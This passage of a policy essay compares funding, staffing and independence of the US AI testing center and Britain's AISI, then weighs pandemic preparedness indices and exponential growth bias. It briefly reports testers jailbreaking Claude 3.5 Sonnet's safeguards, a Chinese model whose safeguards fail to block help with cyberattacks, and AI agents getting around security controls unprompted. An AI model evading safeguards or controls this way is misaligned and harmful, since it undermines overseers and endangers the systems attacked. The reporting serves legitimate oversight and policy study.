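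Much of the difference comes from extra tasks. The center would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, research how to keep AI reliable and under control, and warn the president directly in an emergency. It would also hold copies of companies' models on its own computers, because some tests require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, so FAS wants a facility that is cut off from the internet and could withstand attacks by foreign governments.

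The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Even at $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, a small part of the setup cost. FAS warns that no existing data center is secure enough and that the necessary protection still requires research. Its estimate is therefore less certain than one based on salaries, and a government can't buy this kind of testing quickly at any price.

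| Budget or estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| US testing center, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan |
| US testing center, House authorizing bill | $20 million |
| US testing center, limited version (IFP) | $26 million |
| US testing center, president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million (about $78 million) |
| US testing center, equipped version (IFP) | $84 million |
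| US testing center, Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million |
| Enlarged US center (FAS) | $67 million to $155 million, plus setup |

The estimates for a full testing program are fairly close, ranging from about $70 million to $155 million a year, though they aren't fully independent because IFP used UK AISI as a guide to staffing. They all imply that the American center has between a tenth and a fifth of the funding it needs for its assigned work.

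### Why the estimates differ from Jones's

Jones's recommendation of at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $310 billion for the United States, is about 3,700 times the cost of the equipped center. The two figures are compatible because IFP added up the cost of one office's tasks, while Jones's figure covers everything a society gives up to lower the risk, whoever pays. A country could therefore follow Jones's advice and still need only a small testing office.

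The smaller figure is much easier to defend because the case for it doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction or on Jones's model. An $84 million center costs each American about 25 cents a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the center pays for itself by saving nine lives a year on average, for example by lowering the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by 0.09 percentage points.

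The center's tests can save lives only if companies or officials act on the results, and it can't order them to. But a government could find out within a few years whether companies were changing their models in response to the tests, and it would have risked a few hundred million dollars by then. A trial of a program costing 1% of GDP would be more expensive.

### Asteroids and biological weapons

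Governments also spend little on other novel risks, though for different reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, has a support unit in Geneva. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the unit ran on $1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty has no inspectors, so the unit mostly helps members hold meetings and exchange information. Its budget is small largely because governments have given it so little to do, and tripling that budget would not allow anyone to inspect a laboratory.

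Asteroids have attracted far more money per likely victim. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. NASA is now building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope budgeted at about $1.2 billion, to do much of that work. The same amount would fund the equipped AI center for 14 years.

Asteroid impacts are rare, but astronomers can estimate how many dangerous objects exist and how many remain to be found. Congress could therefore set a target of finding 90% of objects over 140 meters, and NASA could design a telescope to meet it. A telescope also has a price, a launch date and contractors who want to build it. The AI testing center has no comparable target, which helps explain why Obernolte couldn't defend a particular budget to the committee.

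### What voters reward

Elections may also discourage spending on preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared county-level results of US presidential elections with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, meaning measures taken in advance to limit damage. The president's party gained votes where relief spending increased, but preparedness spending brought it no measurable gain. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

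Suppose a president can spend $100 million on either preparedness or relief. By that estimate, preparedness would prevent $1.5 billion of damage, but much of it after the president has left office, and voters can't tell which houses would have flooded without it. People who receive relief know they have received it. A president who wants to win the next election will therefore choose relief, even though preparedness would be better for the public.

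The $15 is an average for projects that governments chose to fund, so the next dollar might achieve less. The study covers floods, storms and other dangers that voters have seen before. The bias would presumably be stronger for a danger nobody has seen, but Healy and Malhotra didn't test that.

Their finding explains large preparedness budgets better than it explains the testing center's. Few voters will ever hear about an extra $70 million in a $7 trillion budget, so legislators risk little by adding it or leaving it out. Both parties and the White House said they wanted the center to have more money, but it lacks supporters who will keep pressing until the money arrives. In April 2026, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for responsible AI, and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for an increase. The signatories were mainly think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and technology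 companies, and the center has no constituency like the hurricane victims who press for disaster relief.

### How the budget calendar adds delay

Even when everyone agrees, new money takes a long time to reach an agency. According to NIST's outline of the process, NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which passes it to the White House budget office, and the president then sends it to Congress. The House and Senate write separate versions and reconcile them. After the president signs the result, NIST drafts a spending plan. It receives the money once Commerce and the White House have reviewed the plan and Congress has approved it.

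The president signed the fiscal 2026 bill on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Agencies then had 45 days, until March, to submit their spending plans. Budget cycles also overlap. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed NIST's 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch, while Congress was deciding on the 2027 budget and the 2028 cycle had its own deadlines.

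A request can therefore be out of date before Congress votes on it. The $27 million request predates Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as a marked jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks. If the stopgap law runs to 19 March 2027, it will end more than ten months after the House committee voted. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow about sevenfold in that period, with no increase in the center's budget.

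The executive branch has some ways to fund the center without waiting for the budget calendar. IFP suggests that NIST could shift money from its other laboratories, or that the Commerce Department could use a fund for one-time expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could also pay the center for tests or lend it staff. The equipped version would cost $57 million more than the president's request, and covering the difference from NIST's own budget would take about 8% from laboratories already facing cuts.

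Congress has also limited this freedom. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 law bars agencies from moving resources except as it allows, and requires them to submit any proposed transfers by July. The "up to $10 million" wording may also be an obstacle. Such rules make it harder to respond to a danger that appears midyear, but legislators have good reasons for them, since an administration that can move money freely can also underfund programs that Congress wants.

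IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's activities. Private money could arrive faster than an appropriation. But AI companies would then help fund the office that tests their models, so the foundation would need strict rules to keep donors from influencing the results.

Multi-year budgets would avoid the annual wait, and FAS recommends one for the enlarged center it proposes. UK AISI already has something similar, so it can plan and hire without worrying that its funding will lapse in October. The drawback is that a multi-year budget relies on an older forecast. DSIT published the institute's figures up to 2030 in October 2025, before anyone had seen what AI models could do in 2026. The department can move money between programs as circumstances change, but any increase for the institute would have to come from something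 else.

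## Whether staff, access and authority are scarcer than money

The US testing center and UK AISI both date from November 2023, and both test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities with the consent of the companies that build them. UK AISI has several times the money, which explains part of the difference in what they have achieved. But the US center suffered its worst setbacks in 2026, when its appropriation was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years.

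### The American center from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), its first tasks included setting standards for testing AI models and giving researchers a place to study new risks. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

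By the end of that year it had published results on both companies' products. In November it reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after testing the model's biological and cyber capabilities, software development skills and safeguards. Its researchers got past the safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. In December the center reported on OpenAI's o1, 13 days after the full model's public release.

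No law established the center, so a new administration was free to change it. MeriTalk reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center kept testing models, although many observers had expected it to stop testing for safety and start promoting AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with more companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them (NIST, 2026).

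The center's leadership was much less stable than its testing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lost the post after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. (It is less clear whether Burns left the center altogether. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first reported this and then withdrew it.)

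The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to name a successor within weeks (Quartz 2026). A department official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (ExecutiveGov). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in early November.

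In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out that month's executive order on frontier AI. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials in a letter to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he argued that the center's public tests of Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

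ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, is too broad in stating that the center "has stopped publishing its research". In July the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST also lists later work on that model's successor, a joint project with UK AISI and two sets of guidance. The pause therefore seems to apply mainly to American models, which are the most capable and the ones the center can test before release. A lack of money doesn't explain the pause, because the center published findings on two American models in late 2024 with the same appropriation.

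### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

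Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events in June give the second view some support. The Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and that Fall was briefed on what it could do. But the outcome depended on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president, and the center's tests apparently had little effect. Making an office independent does little good if nobody seeks its advice.

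But Reuters also reports a claim that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage the center. If so, the White House already had a say in running the center when officials ignored its findings and paused its reports in June, and closer supervision had not yet given the center more influence.

The center can't give orders, so it can affect events only by advising people who have power or by publishing findings that customers, insurers and legislators can use. Reporting to the White House may help it advise, but puts its publishing at risk. The case for this arrangement would be stronger if the center published an unwelcome finding about an American company, or if officials visibly changed a decision because of its tests.

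### What Britain has done differently

By spring 2026, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), the department that runs it. The institute had also released Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which DSIT calls an international reference point.

According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times the funding of the American center and more than three times the staff. Transformer also compared the documents that companies publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. This probably understates the center's work, since the companies choose what to disclose and would leave out classified results. Still, both companies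 are American, so their own government's testers should have been at least as well placed to find these flaws.

Money explains some of this. With almost six times the funding and just over three times the staff, UK AISI has nearly twice as much per employee to spend on salaries, computing and outside research. DSIT has also changed how it recruits. It describes a new unit for finding AI specialists and a program that brings in outside experts, but still lists a failure to build enough skills, particularly digital ones, among its main risks.

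Political support is harder to measure, but the institute has people close to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings about cyberattacks can reach the people who defend against them.

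UK AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Its record shows that a testing office can have influence without legal powers when companies cooperate and ministers listen, but not what would happen if a company refused access or released a model despite a serious warning.

The comparison can't separate the effects of money and political support, because Britain has supplied more of both. The American center's history is more informative, because its appropriation stayed the same while its freedom to publish shrank.

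### From a vacancy to a finding

A bigger budget helps at some stages between advertising a job and getting someone to act on a test result. At others, the obstacle is a rule, or the need for a company's consent or a decision by senior officials.

| Stage | What more money would do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fund more positions | Exceptions to federal salary limits |
| Hiring | Help the center recruit and train staff | Prompt appropriations and stable leadership |
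| Security clearance | Very little | Faster background checks |
| Computing | Solve most of the problem | Secure facilities for the most sensitive tests |
| Access to models | Make cooperation more useful to companies | Companies' consent, or a legal duty |
| Publication | Speed up writing and review | Permission to publish |
| Action on findings | Very little | Officials who listen, or legal powers |

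In January 2026 the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington rose to $197,200, which is $2,000 more than the salary IFP assumed. NIST's 2027 budget request comes to about $204,000 a year, including benefits, for each of the center's new employees. A larger appropriation would let the center hire more people at that rate, but not pay any one researcher much more. Vaintrob recommends higher salaries for skilled technical staff and wider use of special hiring authority, which exempts agencies from some of the ordinary rules.

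Some experts have joined the center despite the low pay. According to Transformer, it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). People may accept a lower salary for work they consider important, but they are less likely to if they expect the office to lose its director, or its freedom to publish, within a few months.

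Hiring also takes time. NIST's request implies that the average recruit would start about three months into the year, even if the money arrived on time. Burns's dismissal points to another difficulty. Few companies build frontier models, so if the White House objects to people who have worked at one of them, the center loses many of its best candidates, whatever salary it offers.

Security clearances matter more as the work becomes more secret. The center's official role is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the June executive order assigned the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers. If a university researcher joined the center for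 two years and waited six months for a clearance, a quarter of the appointment would pass before the researcher could see the classified results. The center's budget can't shorten that wait, because other parts of the government control the process. However, the center runs a taskforce of national security experts from across government, who may already have clearances.

A shortage of computing power is the easiest problem to solve with money, except when testing requires a company's model weights. Those tests would need the secure facility that FAS proposes.

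The center can already assess a model quickly when it doesn't need permission to access it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The center finished its assessment 22 days later and published the summary nine days after that, in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about 22% in those 31 days. This delay is tolerable, so speeding up the tests would gain little.

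The result still came too late to keep the model from attackers, though it could warn defenders. The center found that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of a leading American model released four months earlier, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Anyone could already download the model, and people who run their own copies can get around the safeguards.

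Testing before release could do more, but the company has to agree to it. Companies have reasons to agree, because a good tester finds flaws that would embarrass them later. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But a company's interests diverge from the government's when a test might delay a valuable product while a competitor goes ahead, which is also when the government most needs the result. More money would make the center a more useful partner, but it couldn't guarantee access in such a case.

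The same weakness affects information about accidents. In October 2026 the center helped write guidance for companies whose AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take, such as getting around security controls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends notifying the government of such incidents, which would give officials an early warning. But all ten of its practices are voluntary, so a company with something to hide can stay silent.

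Even good tests change no decisions if nobody acts on the results, however large the testing budget. Suppose a center tests 12 models a year, gets adequate access to half of them, and persuades companies or officials to act on a third of the results from those six. Tripling its staff might raise the number of decisions it changes from two a year to six, but persuading people to act on all six results would do the same with no extra staff.

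Congress has considered several ways to give the center more authority. The House science committee's bill would write the center's duties into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. A separate draft by Obernolte and Trahan would put the center in charge of licensing private auditors. The largest AI companies would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations.

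None of these measures would let the center block a release, and a law that only listed its duties would still let the White House supervise it. To protect the center's independence, Congress could require it to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline, which would cost very little. Officials might object that even a summary could tell attackers which models are worth using, so the law would need a narrow exception for such results. Without a publication requirement, Congress could fund the equipped center that IFP describes and learn nothing from it about American models.

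### When governments are slow to use AI themselves

Vaintrob's argument about the adoption gap is another reason extra staff may not be enough. If AI companies use their own models to work faster and the agencies that oversee them don't, the number of models to test, reports to read and claims to check could grow faster than any agency can hire.

When Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. The Defense Department held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, leaving very little for the civilian agencies that would handle most AI policy. Civilian use was rising, though, and civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI projects in 2024 as in 2023.

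Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because early users gain experience and money that make the next step easier. Agencies also have sensitive data, old computer systems and staff who get little reward for trying something new. An agency that waits may end up relying on an AI company for advice about that company's own products, because nobody on the agency's staff can check the advice.

It is harder to show that adopting AI would fix this. At DSIT, 57% of staff reported that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a 37-hour week, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The figures show that a department can adopt AI faster than its peers, but they are evidence of only small gains. Testing offices might benefit more, since AI can run and score many tests automatically. But METR's disappointing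 experience with AI-designed tests suggests that offices will still need expensive researchers to decide what to test.

The main objection to faster AI adoption is that it could make governments less secure. People who control an agency's AI system could change what it does or use it to reach confidential data. An office that used one company's model to examine that company's other products might miss flaws the model shares with them. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Vaintrob acknowledges these dangers and adds that other countries might respond to American adoption by hurrying their own.

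Delay doesn't remove these dangers. Vaintrob argues that an agency which avoids AI for years may adopt it all at once after a crisis, when it has the least time for testing and the fewest people who understand the technology. The safest course is to start with low-risk uses, test systems thoroughly before using them where a failure would be serious, and keep staff who can take over if a system fails. This requires money for training and modern computer systems, and managers who will accept some failed experiments.

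Vaintrob also suggests building alternatives in the private sector and in countries such as Britain, in case the US government never catches up. UK AISI's tests of American models already partly serve this purpose. American officials can learn about a flaw from the British institute, and the two testing offices have agreed to share research. But a foreign institute depends even more on the companies' goodwill than the American center does, and it answers to a different government. Charlie Bullock, one of the two advocates of radical optionality, told Transformer that because the leading companies are American, the United States should be able to do this work itself.

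## Whether preparedness scores predicted results in the pandemic

Government offices that test AI are too new to show whether capacity built in advance leads to better results in a crisis. The COVID-19 pandemic is a much larger test. Researchers had scored almost every country's preparedness just before it began, so a country's later handling of the virus could not have influenced its score.

The best-known scores come from the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019. Economist Impact, a consulting firm, scored 195 countries using a framework developed with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues) reports that the framework had 140 questions, which analysts answered from public information. They covered six categories: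 preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government. Most concerned things a country had, such as laboratories, trained epidemiologists and emergency plans.

The average preparedness score was 40 out of 100. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Patel and Sridhar (2021) point out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that by December 2021 the United States had recorded more than 700,000 deaths, the most of any country. The United Kingdom had recorded seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a "good outcome".

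These two countries fit a wider pattern. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compared preparedness scores with reported deaths per person in October 2020 and found a correlation of 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per person, the opposite of what we would expect if preparedness saved lives.

### The Lancet study of 177 countries

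Reported deaths are a poor guide, because some countries count deaths better than others and some have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, tried to correct for these differences. It used estimates of infections and deaths from January 2020 to September 2021, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington, had already adjusted for undercounting.

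The researchers split each country's death toll into infections per person and the share of infected people who died. They adjusted both for conditions that governments can't easily change. For infections, these conditions included season, altitude, crowding and national income. For the share who died, these included age, income, obesity, smoking and air pollution. The researchers then checked whether the remaining differences between countries were related to 12 measures of preparedness, taken from the index and a similar evaluation by the World Health Organization (WHO).

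None of the 12 preparedness scores had a meaningful link with either infections or the share of infected people who died. Hospital beds and health spending didn't help explain the results either. Burundi and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but did well on both infections and deaths.

Trust had a much clearer link with infections. Countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted" had fewer infections, and this accounted for 16.5% of the variation between countries. Trust in government accounted for 7.4%, and countries with less corruption also had fewer infections. This is probably because masks, distancing and quarantine work only if most people cooperate, and people cooperate more readily when they expect others to. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates.

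The researchers calculated that there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. Both calculations assume that trust itself caused the difference, but trusting societies also tend to have less inequality and less corruption, and a study of this kind can't separate the effects of the three. Trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained, as did 44% of the variation in the share who died.

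### How better counting can reverse the result

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparedness. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a country would expect in normal times. This figure doesn't depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. To allow for age, they calculated a ratio for each of 183 countries:

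mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate

A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States would have done with the same mix of ages.

A made-up example shows how much these corrections can matter. Countries A and B each have 10 million people. A is well prepared, and 20% of its people are over 65. B is poorly prepared, and only 4% are over 65. In the reference country, the disease killed one in 100 people over 65 and one in 2,000 younger people. At those rates, 24,000 people would die in A, 20,000 of them over 65, and 8,800 would die in B, 4,000 of them over 65.

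Suppose that 18,000 people died in A and 13,200 in B, but A recorded 75% of its deaths and B only 9%. These shares are realistic. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8%. They also found that countries with higher preparedness scores recorded a larger share, even after allowing for income.

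| | Country A (well prepared, older) | Country B (poorly prepared, younger) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 13,500 | 1,188 |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The well-prepared country did 11 times worse than the poorly prepared one on recorded deaths. After correcting for undercounted deaths, it did 36% worse. After also adjusting for age, the poorly prepared country did twice as badly as the well-prepared one.

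The real data showed a similar pattern. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between preparedness scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterward it was −0.39, meaning better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality. The link remained when Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income. A score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, and the world average ratio was 1.79.

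The relationship is still loose, since a correlation of −0.39 means the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score of any country but a worse ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study.

### Which result to believe

The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why they disagree. Excess deaths include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed, and a prepared country may prevent some of those deaths without having fewer infections. The Lancet researchers also adjusted for obesity, smoking and pollution, which Ledesma and colleagues did not. Undercounting and age can't explain the disagreement, because both studies allowed for them and used IHME's estimates.

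The studies also treated income differently. The Lancet researchers first removed its effect from the infection and death figures, then compared what was left with the preparedness scores. Because richer countries tend to have higher scores, this method may attribute some of the effect of preparedness to income. Baum and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.44 between scores and GDP per person. At that level, the method would shrink the apparent effect of preparedness by about a fifth, too little to hide a strong effect.

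A more serious weakness is that Ledesma and colleagues' result depends on IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When they used the WHO's or *The Economist*'s estimates instead, the link between scores and mortality disappeared. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and many in Asia have no reliable death records, so all three groups estimated those deaths with statistical models. For countries with low scores, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. In the example above, halving country B's deaths would give it the same ratio as country A, and dividing them by three would make country B look better than country A, despite its poor preparation.

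Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two appear to rely more on officially reported deaths. They cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported. This is good evidence that undercounting was severe, but it doesn't show that IHME's figures are right for dozens of other countries. Several members of the team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, so confirmation by others would be more valuable.

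Later studies have only partly confirmed this. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the guesswork by studying only the 59 countries that had complete monthly death records and index scores. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, which produced most of the overall pattern. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, and few poor countries keep complete records, so this study doesn't rule out a benefit from preparedness.

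Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, separated islands from other countries. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 in other countries, and an island's score made no meaningful difference to its excess mortality. Islands could close their borders, so some of them kept the virus out despite weak health systems. In other countries, higher scores predicted lower mortality even after adjusting for income and corruption. A score ten points higher was associated with about 27% fewer excess deaths. This is the strongest result in favor of the index, but it relies on modeled estimates of deaths from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates.

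The date of the comparison also matters. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and COVID-19 death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. One possible reason is that the virus first reached countries with busy airports, many of which had high scores, so comparisons made in the first few months partly measured where the virus had arrived.

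Comparing American states avoids many of the differences between national systems, but it doesn't give a clear answer either. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested two other preparedness indices in three periods of 2020. Better-prepared states reported more COVID-19 deaths in the first period, while states with higher scores on one index had lower excess mortality in the second. Boyce found no other significant links.

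All these studies compare whole populations that differ in many ways, and there are fewer than 200 countries to compare. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) notes that researchers have proposed too many explanations to test in a single statistical model, so it averages the results of many models. The strength of the rule of law stood out as an explanation, along with rainfall and sea borders.

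The evidence suggests that the scores partly predicted how countries would fare, mainly because countries with high scores tended to be wealthy and have well-run institutions. In the studies by Ledesma, Jang, Boyd and their colleagues, the risk environment had the strongest link with mortality of any category. It includes political stability and public confidence, which a health ministry can't buy with a preparedness budget. There is less evidence that more laboratories or better plans helped when countries were otherwise similar, though Jang and colleagues found lower mortality where early detection was stronger.

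### Capacity that went unused and capacity built in a hurry

The index's creators never meant it to forecast death rates. Rose and colleagues compare it to a fire inspection, which can show whether a building's alarms work but not whether people will leave when they hear one.

The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, but Baum and colleagues argue that political interference kept the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying that expertise. Patel and Sridhar report that Britain spent $736 million on seven emergency hospitals but hardly used them because it lacked the trained staff to run them. The index also could not record in advance how soon a government would order a lockdown.

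After the pandemic started, some countries instead built the capacity they had lacked. In February 2020 only two laboratories in Africa could test for the virus, but by April 43 African countries could diagnose it. Rose and colleagues found indirect signs of similar catching up. Countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had fewer excess deaths 300 days after their first case, but most of that advantage had gone by day 500. One of these countries, South Korea, had reformed its system after a MERS outbreak in 2015.

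The value of preparation is harder to measure when countries catch up during a pandemic. If a country with a low score in 2019 builds laboratories in two months, that score no longer describes it, and the link between scores and deaths weakens even if early preparation saved lives elsewhere. The delay also does harm that may not show up in the final figures, since an outbreak that doubled every week would grow more than 250-fold in those two months.

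### Indices of readiness for AI

Several organizations now score governments' readiness for AI in much the same way. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, use of AI in the public sector, development and diffusion, and resilience. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, the index measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* reports that countries differ mainly in governance, data and skills.

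The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index is more economic, covering digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labor policies, innovation and trade links, and regulation. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) focuses on AI governance and scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, using policy documents among other evidence.

No published study appears to have tested any of these indices against how well governments dealt with harm from AI. Two of the three also measure more than the ability to handle danger. A government that uses AI in many public services would score higher for it on the Oxford Insights index, but it would also have more systems that could fail or be attacked.

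The pandemic suggests how scores for AI preparedness could mislead. An index that gives credit for having an AI testing office would credit the United States even if officials kept that office from publishing its findings. Counts of AI-related accidents and attacks could also mislead, as recorded deaths did in the pandemic, because a country that looks harder for them will find more. The best-prepared governments may therefore appear to have the worst records.

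Researchers could set up a fairer test before the next crisis by recording the scores now, waiting for a security flaw in software used worldwide, and comparing how long governments take to repair their own systems. Independent scans of those systems would give a better measure than governments' own reports. The comparison would also have to allow for income, since a richer country would probably have both a higher score and more staff to make the repairs.

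## How governments have acted when a threat was doubling

A laboratory or an emergency plan helps only if officials use it soon enough. When a threat is doubling, the best time to act is often while it still looks small. Officials must then trust a calculation over what they can see, and ask the public to make sacrifices based on that calculation.

### Why people underestimate doubling

People tend to underestimate compounding growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, then asked what it would be five years later. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In tasks like this, it was common for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.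 Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their answers.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested how well people understand exponential growth in an epidemic. Participants considered a country with 974 cases, doubling every three days, where public health measures would slow the doubling to every eight days. After 30 days, there would be about a million cases without the measures and about 13,000 with them. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. They did better when the growth was described as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. When participants were asked how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was correct.

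Correcting the error can also change people's opinions. Joris Lammers and colleagues surveyed Americans in late March 2020 and found that they tended to think of the virus's growth as linear. Participants who were warned about this mistake gave higher estimates of the growth and expressed more support for social distancing. The 1975 result suggests that such warnings don't always work, and it is easier to express support in a survey than to stay home for weeks.

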